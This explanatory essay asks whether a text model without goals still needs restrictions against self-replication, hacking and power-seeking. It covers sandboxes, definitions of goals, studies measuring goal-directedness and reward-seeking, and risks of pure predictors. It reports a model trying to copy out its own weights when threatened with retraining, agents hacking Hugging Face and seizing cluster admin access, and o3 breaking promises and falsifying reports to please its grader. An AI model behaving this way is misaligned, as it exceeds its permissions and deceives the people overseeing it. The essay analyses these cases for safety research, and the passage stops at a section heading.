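# Does a powerful AI without goals need to be restricted from self-replication, hacking and gaining power?

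## The claim and the terms it uses

A text model, usually called a large language model, is a neural network that takes text and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. As the models have grown more capable, many researchers have come to worry that one might copy itself to other computers, break into systems or gather power without being asked to, and AI companies restrict their models partly for that reason. A common objection is that a text model has no goals, so it would never do these things of its own accord, and that ordinary precautions (a short list of what the program may access, and an isolated network) are enough to handle any remaining danger.

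People have made this objection since at least 2020, when OpenAI released the text model GPT-3. Some mean that the fear is silly, while others make the more guarded claim that a careful developer could build a powerful model without goals.

### How text becomes action

A text model writes one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The software that runs it first splits the input into tokens. The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Given "The ship sailed into the", it might give "harbour" 40 per cent, "bay" 15 per cent and thousands of other tokens tiny amounts. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this a few hundred times to produce a paragraph. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation,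 the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun says the method suits language because the number of possible words is limited, so a probability for each is easy to produce, whereas nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first run the network over a large body of text and adjust it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is a base model. Most commercial models then get further training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scores well. "Text model" covers both kinds, and people who say that a text model has no goals do not always specify which they mean.

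Output of this sort has no effect until a person reads it or a program carries it out. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions and the results come back to it as input. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, describes such systems as repeated calls to a text model in pursuit of goals that someone has written in plain language. Suppose a programmer wants an agent to repair failing software. The surrounding program, or scaffold, sends the model the instruction, a list of tools and the format for requesting each one. The model outputs a request in that format, such as a request to open a certain file. The scaffold opens the file and adds the contents to the text. The model is run again on the longer text and produces an edit. The scaffold makes the edit, tests the software and adds the error message.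 This continues until the model outputs that the job is done or the scaffold reaches a limit on the number of rounds. At every round the network does what it did with the ship and the harbour, except that a program now acts on the result.

### Limits inside the model and outside it

Permissions are the files, accounts, tools and services that a program may use. An agent that sorts someone's email needs the mailbox but not the payroll database, so a careful administrator withholds the database. Security engineers call this practice least privilege. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that execute a model's actions, with limits on what code may run and on whether it can affect the outside world. The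 company also turns off internet access for some tasks. Open Interpreter is a tool that lets a text model run code on the user's own machine. Its *Best Practices* recommends a sandbox as the safest way to use the tool, because a sandbox "completely isolates" the code from the rest of the system.

Both of these are technical restrictions, which something outside the model enforces whatever the model outputs. If the scaffold holds no password for the payroll database, any request the model makes to open the database fails. A behavioural restriction comes from the model's training or instructions. For instance, a developer might train a model to refuse when a user asks it to break into a computer, which makes the harmful output improbable.

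Behavioural and technical restrictions can each be in force without the other. In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the company had switched off some of the usual guardrails, which are behavioural restrictions, because refusals would have spoiled the measurement. It still relied on a technical restriction, keeping the test computers isolated from the internet.

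### The three behaviours

Self-replication means that a model sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. A model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, so to replicate it must first get the file out and then find a machine that can run it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* recalls a controlled test in 2025 in which testers led Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 to believe that a hostile party was about to retrain it. The model then tried to steal and back up its own weights, which would be the first step of replication.

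Hacking means getting into a computer system without the owner's permission. OpenAI reports that during the July 2026 tests, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the test problems.

Gaining power means acquiring access, resources or influence beyond what the task calls for. The term covers small cases as well as control of armies or governments. In the same episode, each agent was assigned to exploit a given piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, but the agents also obtained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

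For each behaviour, a system's capability is what it can do when someone tells it to and it tries, and its propensity is how often it does the thing without being told. People who say that a powerful model has no goals accept that it may be highly capable, for example at hacking, but deny that it has the propensity.

### The argument in steps

Written out as premises, the objection looks like this:

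1. Self-replication, hacking and gaining power come from pursuing goals.
2. This model has no goals.
3. So the remaining danger comes only from what people ask of it and from accidents.
4. Limited permissions and a sandboxed network contain that danger.

Conclusion: the model poses little danger.

The classic source for the first premise is *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun in Scientific American. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. Intelligence provides the means to pursue goals, but it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do." Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and AI systems never went through natural selection. Many of the people most worried about AI would accept a good part of this. In *Superintelligent Agents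 Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also trace self-preservation and power-seeking to the pursuit of goals, but they expect capable agents to develop both almost regardless of their initial goal. For the argument to work, "come from pursuing goals" has to mean "come only from pursuing goals", because otherwise a model without goals might still show these behaviors.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* gives the fullest list of reasons for the second premise. The essay attributes them to a confident engineer, then disputes that they are enough. The engineer argues that the model has no wants, because nothing in its training ever rewarded it for gathering resources to become a better thinker. It also has no memory, so it cannot plan beyond a single pass through the network, and although it knows about the real world, it has no preference for acting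 on the real world over a fictional one. A participant in the forum discussion *How would a language model become goal-directed* concedes that predicting the next token is technically a goal, but not an "interesting" one, because it does not imply doing anything in the world. Much depends on what counts as a goal, and there are several competing definitions.

If the first two premises hold, the model will not start trouble by itself, and the third premise covers two remaining dangers. Someone may ask the model to help break into a company's servers, or the model may misunderstand a command and delete the wrong folder. This step is sound only if requests and accidents are the only other sources of danger. One contributor to *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT*, an early forum discussion about GPT-3, attributed the remaining concerns mostly to misuse and to people building more dangerous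 systems on top of the model. The contributor also made a deliberately silly comparison with a warning that a graphing calculator is safe only because it is too stupid to see that murdering its owner would help it multiply numbers. The mistake in that warning is probably in how it uses the word "goal", and the contributor suspected that talk about text models might contain a less obvious version of the same mistake.

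The fourth premise is the only one about the systems around the model, and it has to cover all misuse and accidents. The closest current research is from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. Its researchers think agency depends on affordances (roughly, what a system can do to its surroundings), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. They plan to limit the first two and make intelligence as high as possible. This design goal is close to "no goals plus limited permissions".

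### Two ways of needing a restriction

Whether such a model "would need explicit restriction" depends on what the phrase means. It may mean holding back something the system already tends to do. Or it may mean blocking something the system has no tendency to do, because the harm could come about in some other way, just as manufacturers fit blade guards to table saws to prevent accidents.

One can consistently deny the first need and accept the second, and several writers do something like it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They still want strong defences, with the main ones outside the model.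 A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, which only the attacker has, so they put more trust in email filters, browser protections and the security features of operating systems. They add that the same defences would help if misalignment proved real.

LawZero's own design has the same structure. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a model that estimates how probable statements are, with no preference about the effects of its estimates. Separate code that people can audit carries out any actions the larger system has to take. They still add a guardrail to the output. The predictor estimates how much more likely a given harm becomes if the system releases an answer than if it withholds it, and the system withholds the answer if the increase is above a set threshold.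 Their safety argument covers hidden goals arising inside the predictor, but not deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, the two dangers that the third premise does not rule out. *AI Safety* (2026), which discusses this design, treats a goal-free predictor and operational controls on the whole system as complementary, each covering gaps in the other.

The four-step argument already includes the second need, since permissions and a sandbox are restrictions. Its defenders deny the first need, and they usually also deny that the barriers must be stronger than ordinary engineering would make them. How strong the barriers must be depends a good deal on what might push against them.

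### Who holds the view

The claim appeals partly because of a healthy suspicion of treating machines as people. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) warns that the better language models become at mimicking human language, the more readily people see them as human-like, and that words such as "believes" and "thinks" make this worse. After the Hugging Face break-in, some members of the public took this suspicion further. "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action," one of them told Platformer. The column's author disagreed but saw some merit in the instinct, because talk of a model's intentions can shift blame away from the company that built it.

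The view also fits the way many engineers think about their products, as tools, and there is an older proposal to build AI as a tool on purpose. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a text model to a forklift. A forklift makes its driver stronger than any weightlifter but has no destination of its own, and a text model might similarly lend intelligence to its user, which Barak notes could be another AI. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that people will still be the boss of AI systems that are better than they are at solving individual problems. Fortune (2026) reports that he does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. The view is also appealing in practice because companies already know how to set permissions and run sandboxes.

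Bengio's position is the hardest of these to classify. He told Fortune in January 2026 that he was "very confident" that AI systems without hidden goals are possible, but he does not think companies are building them now. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that the usual training method can give a model goals that nobody chose, either when the model learns to imitate human writing or when it is later rewarded for answers that users approve of.

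## What it means for a text model to have no goals

People who disagree about whether a text model has goals often mean different things by "goal". Four meanings matter here, and a model can have a goal in one sense but not in another.

A final goal is an outcome a system pursues for its own sake, across situations. Most parents have their children's welfare as a final goal, and it affects what they do at work and at home without their being asked. A task goal is an outcome a system pursues because an instruction asked for it, and only while the task lasts, as when a temporary clerk is told to file invoices. The training objective is the score that training adjusted the network to improve, such as the probability given to the correct next token. A portrayed goal belongs to a character in the text the model is producing, in the way that revenge on Claudius is Hamlet's goal and not Shakespeare's.

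Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a scene in which a burglar plans to rob a museum. The burglar's portrayed goal is to steal the jewels. The chatbot's task goal, if it has one, is to finish the scene. Its training objective was to predict text and, later, to produce answers that graders rated highly. A reader can't tell from the scene whether the chatbot also has a final goal, because a final goal would have to show up in its other work too, such as recipes and computer code.

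### Why a predictor need not want to predict

Training a text model to predict text does not necessarily give the model the goal of predicting text. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use a bottle cap to illustrate the difference. A cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that would, but the cap itself does no searching. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. By that definition, a training procedure and a planning program are both optimizers, but a network that classifies photographs is generally more like the cap.

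Even when training produces an optimizer, its objective may differ from the training objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" compares this to evolution, which favoured whatever spread an organism's genes and ended up producing people, who make their own plans and sometimes decide not to have children. The paper also describes an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might go to the doors or to the red objects, since either objective would have earned the same scores in training.

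*Simulators*, a 2022 essay published under the name Janus, describes how a text model would behave if it wanted to predict text. It would try to make its text easier to predict, for instance by producing very predictable output. It would also try to become a better predictor and to stop people from switching it off, since it can't predict anything while it is off. A post on Astral Codex Ten about the essay adds that a person whose job was to predict the words of a manuscript might call the librarian at Oxford and ask what it says. The text model GPT could probably explain how to make such a call, but it just keeps producing probabilities.

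Janus sees nothing in predictive training that would encourage any of this. The network trains on existing text, so its outputs never change what it has to predict later. Training therefore never rewards an output for making later predictions easier.

This argument is good but limited. It removes one reason to expect a base model to want accurate predictions, but it doesn't establish what the network contains, which Hubinger and colleagues treat as a question of internal structure. It also applies only to predictive training, because in reinforcement learning the score depends on the consequences of the model's actions.

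### Blocking the usual route

We can test whether a system is pursuing an outcome by blocking its usual route and seeing whether it finds another. William James illustrated the idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone covers the magnet with a card, they press against the card and never go round its edge. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly, but when he meets a wall, he climbs it or finds some other way. He keeps the same end and changes his path as often as he needs to, whereas the filings' path is fixed, whether or not it reaches the magnet.

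James treated passing the test as the mark of a mind, but the test can be useful without showing that. His own examples include frogs without their cerebral hemispheres, which often still find their way out from under an upturned glass in water. An observer can say that such a frog is heading for air without deciding whether it experiences anything.

A route planner passes this test, because it sends the driver through the tunnel when the bridge is closed. But it searches only the roads on its map. If every road is closed, it doesn't look for a ferry or try to get a road reopened. When the driver enters a new destination, the planner drops the old one at once.

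A chess program is similar. If its opponent defends against an attack on the king, it finds another, after searching far more alternatives than a person could. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, replying to readers of his July 2026 essay *What Does AI Want?*, points out that it is indifferent to being switched off just before its winning move. Both programs pursue an outcome flexibly within a small set of permitted moves and show no sign of pursuing it anywhere else.

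When a base model is continuing a villain's speech, the result of a test for goals depends on where the tester puts the obstacle. If the tester adds a line saying that the guards have changed the lock on the vault, the model will probably have the villain find another way in, because villains in fiction usually do, and so the character passes the test. If the tester instead interrupts the speech with a new chapter heading and a sentence about growing tomatoes, the model will most likely continue writing about tomatoes and not return to the vault. *Simulators* adds that the model may well produce the obstacle that ruins the villain's plan, since an ambitious villain undone by his own hubris is also a familiar story.

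The last case is a chatbot told to summarise the sales figures in a file that turns out to be missing. Without tools, it can only report the problem or invent the figures. If it runs as an agent with access to the disk, it might look in other folders, find an older copy or rebuild the figures from invoices, and any of these would be evidence of a task goal. Looking in other folders is ordinary diligence, but using a colleague's password to open a locked one is hacking. If the agent stops and reports the missing file, it may have only a weak task goal, it may lack the skill to search, or its developers may have trained it to ask before improvising.

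To tell a task goal from a final goal, a tester has to cancel the task, or assign an unrelated one, and see whether the system keeps working towards the same outcome. Seeing the system find another route is not enough, because it could do that with either kind of goal.

### The role-play view

In the villain's speech, the character strives for something and the network does not. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), an influential paper, describes chatbots in a similar way. In its account, a developer turns a base model into a chatbot by putting a hidden text before the user's words. This text contains a note that a conversation with an assistant follows, a short description of the assistant, and some sample dialogue. The model continues the text like a play script, in which the assistant is a character. As the conversation continues, a user can turn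 that character, deliberately or not, into a rejected lover or a rogue computer, because the training text contains many examples of both.

"Role play with large language models" argues that a text model, unlike an actor, does not learn one part in advance. It uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. The model makes each answer fit the earlier ones and at the end names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. According to the paper, characters work the same way. Many are consistent with the text so far, and each new line rules some out. The paper also notes that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue, and many models now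 write out reasoning before they answer.

"Role-Play with Large Language Models" borrows terms from Janus, calling the characters simulacra and the network with its sampling software the simulator. In this account, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, though its characters can appear to have them, and it does not play those characters to carry out a hidden plan.

Shanahan and colleagues limit this account to base models. They do not know how far it applies after reinforcement learning, when the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down. The Astral Codex Ten post extends the account to ChatGPT. According to the post, human raters rewarded the model for sounding helpful, harmless and honest, so it now plays one character, a helpful assistant, instead of thousands.

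The role-play view is less comforting if the same character appears in every conversation. The character's goals then hold across situations, which is a large part of what makes a goal final. It would be hard to tell from outside whether a network wants something or always plays a character who wants it. Shanahan and colleagues accept a similar point, writing that once a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one looks "a little moot".

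### Attempts at measurement

An agent that gives up on a missing file might be unable to find it or might not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure that separates the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it like this:

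goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (full-use score − random score)

The random score is what random actions would earn, and the full-use score is what the model would earn if it used all its ability. Suppose that random stacking produces towers averaging 15 centimetres, that a model using all its ability should average 18, and that its towers actually average 17. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with little ability can still score 1 if it uses all the ability it has.

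The researchers gave each model simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading contained a random error, so repeated readings gave a better estimate. They first tested how well each model could estimate a single block's height as a separate task. Then they asked it to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and compared its towers with those its measuring skill should have allowed. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

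Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they appeared to fall a little short on tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but its performance remained well below what its skills allowed.

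One of their additional tests resembles the missing-file case. A model had to stack 15 blocks, and the simulation knocked the tower down when it reached a preset height. The model could then give up or start again. Except for the Gemini models, models that persisted more on this test also scored higher on the main tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something fairly stable about a model.

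The models tested were from early 2025, and the team left out reasoning models because those models kept making up the simulation's replies. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about agents in late 2026. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, so it would miss any goal a model had picked up in training.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside the network. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate text mazes from 7 to 15 squares across. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, but the prompt had explained what keys and doors do, which made this an easy version of the blocked-route test.

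When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards it. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction did not always override this association. The tendency is hard to classify. It is not a task goal, because nobody asked for it, but it seems too weak and local to count as a final goal, so real networks may fit the four senses only roughly.

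To find out how the model represented the maze, the team trained a second, small network to reconstruct it from the model's internal activity. This network identified around 70 per cent of the squares correctly and put the goal in roughly the right place. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were good moves in the reconstructed one. Many of the failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate internal map, but a purely behavioural test would count them as weak pursuit of the goal. It is less certain that the map guides the model's moves, because changing the internal activity at a single layer did not reliably change them.

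### Do real goals need interests?

According to Boudry, a model that finds a way past a locked door doesn't necessarily have goals in the sense people fear. He thinks it is an accident of language that we use the word "goal" for two very different things. Evolved creatures have drives that hold in every context, that they cannot bargain away, and that come with a deep impulse to stay alive, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context and involve no sense of self. In his view, stories about AI seizing power depend on treating a digital system's targets as if they were an evolved creature's drives.

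Boudry argues that genes have something at stake and deployed models don't, using deception as his example. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone, and neither do its genes, but the genes have an interest in the result because their future numbers depend on it. A deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools a particular user. Boudry concludes that such a model produces only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that professes undying love produces only the appearance of romance.

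Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a more detailed version of the argument, similar to Zador and LeCun's point about natural selection. Organisms have to keep rebuilding themselves against disturbance, so a thirsty animal will travel far to find water, whereas a ball pushed off course does not come back. If a data centre loses power, the model stops, and staff have to restore the supply. Heylighen calls text models "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from someone else, the user who writes the prompt.

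The weak point in both versions is the assumption that only evolution can produce lasting goals, which does not follow from its having produced them in animals. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as essentially a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution. The difference, on this account, is that developers select models for usefulness, while nature selects organisms for survival. This claim about what training rewards could be wrong for some kinds of training.

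A more practical reply is that danger depends only on behaviour. One of Boudry's readers argued that a system needs no malice to work against people, only great competence at whatever it is optimising. If an agent wipes a hospital's records, the harm is the same whether or not the agent had a stake in the outcome. Boudry grants much of this. He thinks a model might copy self-preservation from human writing, that the copy could be "behaviorally indistinguishable" from real self-preservation, and that long-running autonomous agents without proper guardrails should face hard limits. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

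The disagreement is about behaviour as well as wording. If a model's goals are confined to its tasks, it should abandon them when someone cancels the task, and it should not resist shutdown for reasons of its own. Boudry says there is no evidence that the agent behind the Hugging Face break-in resisted once the company's security team intervened. That fits his view, but it is one incident, and an agent that had lost its access may have had few ways to resist. He adds that programmers should always keep the power to overrule a system's objectives, and he sees no reason why this would be impossible. That is a sensible demand to make of developers, but it does not show that existing systems meet it.

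### Which senses could be true

A base model may well have no final goal. Predictive training doesn't push it toward one, and its output changes direction as soon as the text does. It may also have no task goals of its own. Astral Codex Ten describes an early model that bungled a direct command to write a poem about trees, because it treated the instruction as more text to continue. But a base model certainly had a training objective, and it will produce portrayed goals whenever the text contains someone who wants something. Given a script about a diligent assistant, it can portray a task goal convincingly enough for a program to act on the output.

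It is no longer believable that a 2026 model trained to finish long tasks has no task goals. Developers train it to keep going when a file is missing or a test fails, because it would be useless if it stopped at the first obstacle. It has also had several training objectives, and it usually plays the same assistant from one conversation to the next. It could still lack final goals. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes most current systems as responding to prompts without keeping stable goals across interactions. This is some evidence that they lack final goals, but the measurements above did not test for such goals, and an occasional or well-hidden one would be hard to find.

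So the claim that a 2026 agent has no goals can be true, at most, of final goals. The argument's first premise must then mean that self-replication, hacking and gaining power come only from final goals. That is much harder to believe, because an agent with only a task goal might break into a system to get around an obstacle.

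## Whether a powerful model can be trained without acquiring goals

Agents trained on long tasks have task goals. Whether training also gives a model final goals is an open question, and the answer depends on the kind of training. Training a network to predict existing text does little to favor final goals, while reinforcement learning on long tasks favors them more.

### Training on prediction alone

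Janus pointed out that predictive training never rewards an output for its effects, because the text being predicted is already written. Suppose part of the network began by chance to encode a lasting goal, such as getting people to buy a certain brand of computer. If the goal affected the predictions, say by making praise of the brand look more probable than it is, the score would fall and later adjustments would weaken whatever caused the error. If the goal had no effect on the predictions, training would neither remove nor strengthen it.

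The argument has a gap, because a goal might lead a network to predict well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several kinds of network that would all do well in predictive training, so training scores cannot be used to distinguish them. The network could be a plain model of the world that outputs its predictions of what it will see, an agent that wants to make as few errors as possible, or a deceptive agent that predicts well for now because it hopes to gain power later. Hubinger and colleagues think predictive training is relatively unlikely to produce the deceptive agent. They consider prediction the easiest case they know of for getting a network to aim at what its training objective measures, mainly because the objective is so simple. They hope that tools for inspecting networks can cover the remaining risk.

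They also accept that a good predictor has to do some planning. A network that predicts tomorrow's posts on a web forum can't model the whole world, so it has to choose which parts to model carefully. It is therefore an optimizer in the sense of the bottle-cap comparison, because it searches for a good way to use its own computation. That search is about as narrow as a route planner's search for a quick road, but Hubinger and colleagues count it as one more thing that training could get wrong.

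### Training on long tasks

In reinforcement learning on long tasks, a developer has the model attempt a job, such as repairing a large program, several times. Each attempt may take hundreds of actions. An automated grader scores the final result, often by running tests on the repaired program, and training then strengthens the actions in the better attempts. Unlike training on prediction, this rewards outputs for their effects. For example, an early decision to search the documentation becomes more likely because a test passed two hours later.

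Such training builds task goals, but these differ from task to task. A final goal would have to be an aim that increases reward in nearly all tasks. The obvious candidate is to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, a page of brief posts, distinguishes seeking reward from reward hacking, which means earning a high score through actions the designers did not intend. A well-known game-playing program hacked its reward by steering a boat in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of reward and so could not seek it. A model can also seek reward without hacking. For example, it might write honest code because it worked out that the grader would probably catch a faked test pass.

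How fast such a habit spreads depends on how common it already is and how much it helps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for a type of reinforcement learning in which the training program compares a group of attempts at the same task:

growth per batch = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that contain the behaviour, Ā is how far above the group's average those attempts score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The growth is on a logarithmic scale. If attempts with the behaviour score one standard deviation higher than attempts without it, then Ā equals 1 − π. When one attempt in a hundred contains the behaviour, π × Ā is about 0.01. When half of them do, it is 0.25, so training reinforces the behaviour 25 times as strongly. A useful behaviour can therefore stay rare through much of a training run and then spread quickly, but training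 does not reinforce it if it never appears.

Beam's developers compared predicted and actual gains across 318 training runs. They found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning is a good guide to its behaviour afterwards, but that some behaviours become much more or less common. The starting point matters for goals because a base model can portray schemers, flatterers and cheats, and probably shows many of their habits occasionally before reinforcement learning begins.

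Variety in the training tasks should favour reward-seeking over narrower tricks. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. With 10 kinds, training has 1,000 chances to strengthen a trick that works in only one of them. With 1,000 kinds, it has only 10. Reward-seeking can help in every kind of task, so training has 10,000 chances to strengthen it either way. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy mathematical model, concludes that enough variety lets reward-seeking win even when it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

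Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) takes a more general approach to the same problem. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it in experiments on a range of models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

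Variety in training should also spread useful skills such as arithmetic and careful reading, since they help with almost every task. Developers want variety because it makes models generally capable, and they can't easily keep that benefit while removing the pressure towards reward-seeking.

### An attempt to measure reward-seeking

A model that aims for a high score from its grader and a model that does what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes between them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

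The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used a text model to write thousands of false documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one collection, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. In a second collection, the preferences were reversed. The team trained one copy of the model on each collection and gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. Neither kind of quotation mark is better, so a difference between the copies showed whose preference the model gave more weight. The documents had to include both preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too.

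They applied this method to four stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without safety training. At each stage they trained 36 copies, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU law that served as a control. On average over 14 sets of programming tasks, copies from later stages sided more with the grader in every pairing that included it. Results for the other pairings changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

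Højmark and colleagues then ran the experiment with honesty in place of quotation marks. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
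|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's 87 per cent is close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. So it could keep promises, but it usually did so only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

Two tests support the method. When the team deliberately trained models to favour one party, the method identified the right party in most cases. The team also tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led to cheating on programming tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

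The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo may have had too little training of the relevant kind, or its training may have been better designed. The false documents may also not have had their intended effect on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their own procedure many times, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

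The late o3 model comes closer to having a final goal than the maze-solving model that kept fetching a useless key. It favoured the grader across many tasks without being asked to, and this preference could outweigh a promise. But the experiments don't show it working towards reward when it has no task, or protecting its source of reward. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as behaviour that occurs in particular kinds of situation, and their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses it as a means to something else.

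### Worries about a pure predictor

One way to avoid this pressure is to stop after predictive training and get useful work out of the model by choosing the text it continues. For example, given the title and opening of a report by excellent researchers, it would write the rest. Hubinger and colleagues examined how much useful work this could produce with a very capable predictor, and found serious problems even when they assumed that the network was only predicting.

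To continue a text, the model has to infer who wrote it, and the most likely author may be a dangerous AI. When Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI, the output ended with a credit to "an AI writer". They compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game would probably have come from human masters in 1990 but from computers by 2022.

A request for an extraordinary scientific result has a similar effect. Suppose a predictor assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will publish a solution to some hard problem within a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile AI will publish something that looks like one. If the prompt shows that a solution has appeared, then by the predictor's estimates the hostile AI is ten times as likely as people to have written it. The predictor would then write what it predicts that AI would write, and the result could be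 manipulative even though the network itself has no goal of manipulating anyone.

Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model never learns to expect an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this would be enough. If some AI text slipped through, the model would no longer learn that authors are always human. A hostile AI could also persuade people to write on its behalf. They are more hopeful about asking the model only for work that some group of people could conceivably do, which limits what a pure predictor can safely deliver. Within that limit, they expect it to keep up with agents fairly well, since it can predict people who plan. The main exception is breaking a long problem into parts, because the division that suits a person may not suit the model.

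A prediction can also change what it predicts. For example, if investors act on a model's forecast that share prices will fall, they sell, and prices fall. Predictive training neither rewards nor penalises a model for exploiting such influence. If the model does take its influence into account, its most accurate forecast may be one that makes itself come true, and it will push the world towards whatever is easy to predict. That could include people's deaths, because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

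Asking the model what would happen if nobody ever read its forecast may not solve the problem. People seldom ignore a powerful forecasting system, so the model might infer that they did so because a hostile AI had already taken over. Other AI systems might also guess what the forecast would have been, and people might act on those guesses. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the question would probably have to be about a world without powerful AI.

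They were also unsure whether a model is still a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and warned that their methods would offer no safety if it wasn't. The o3 study involved reinforcement learning aimed at capability instead, and the later evidence on that kind is discouraging. It is hard to describe a model as merely predicting text if it breaks a promise because it thinks the grader wants the job finished.

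### Scientist AI

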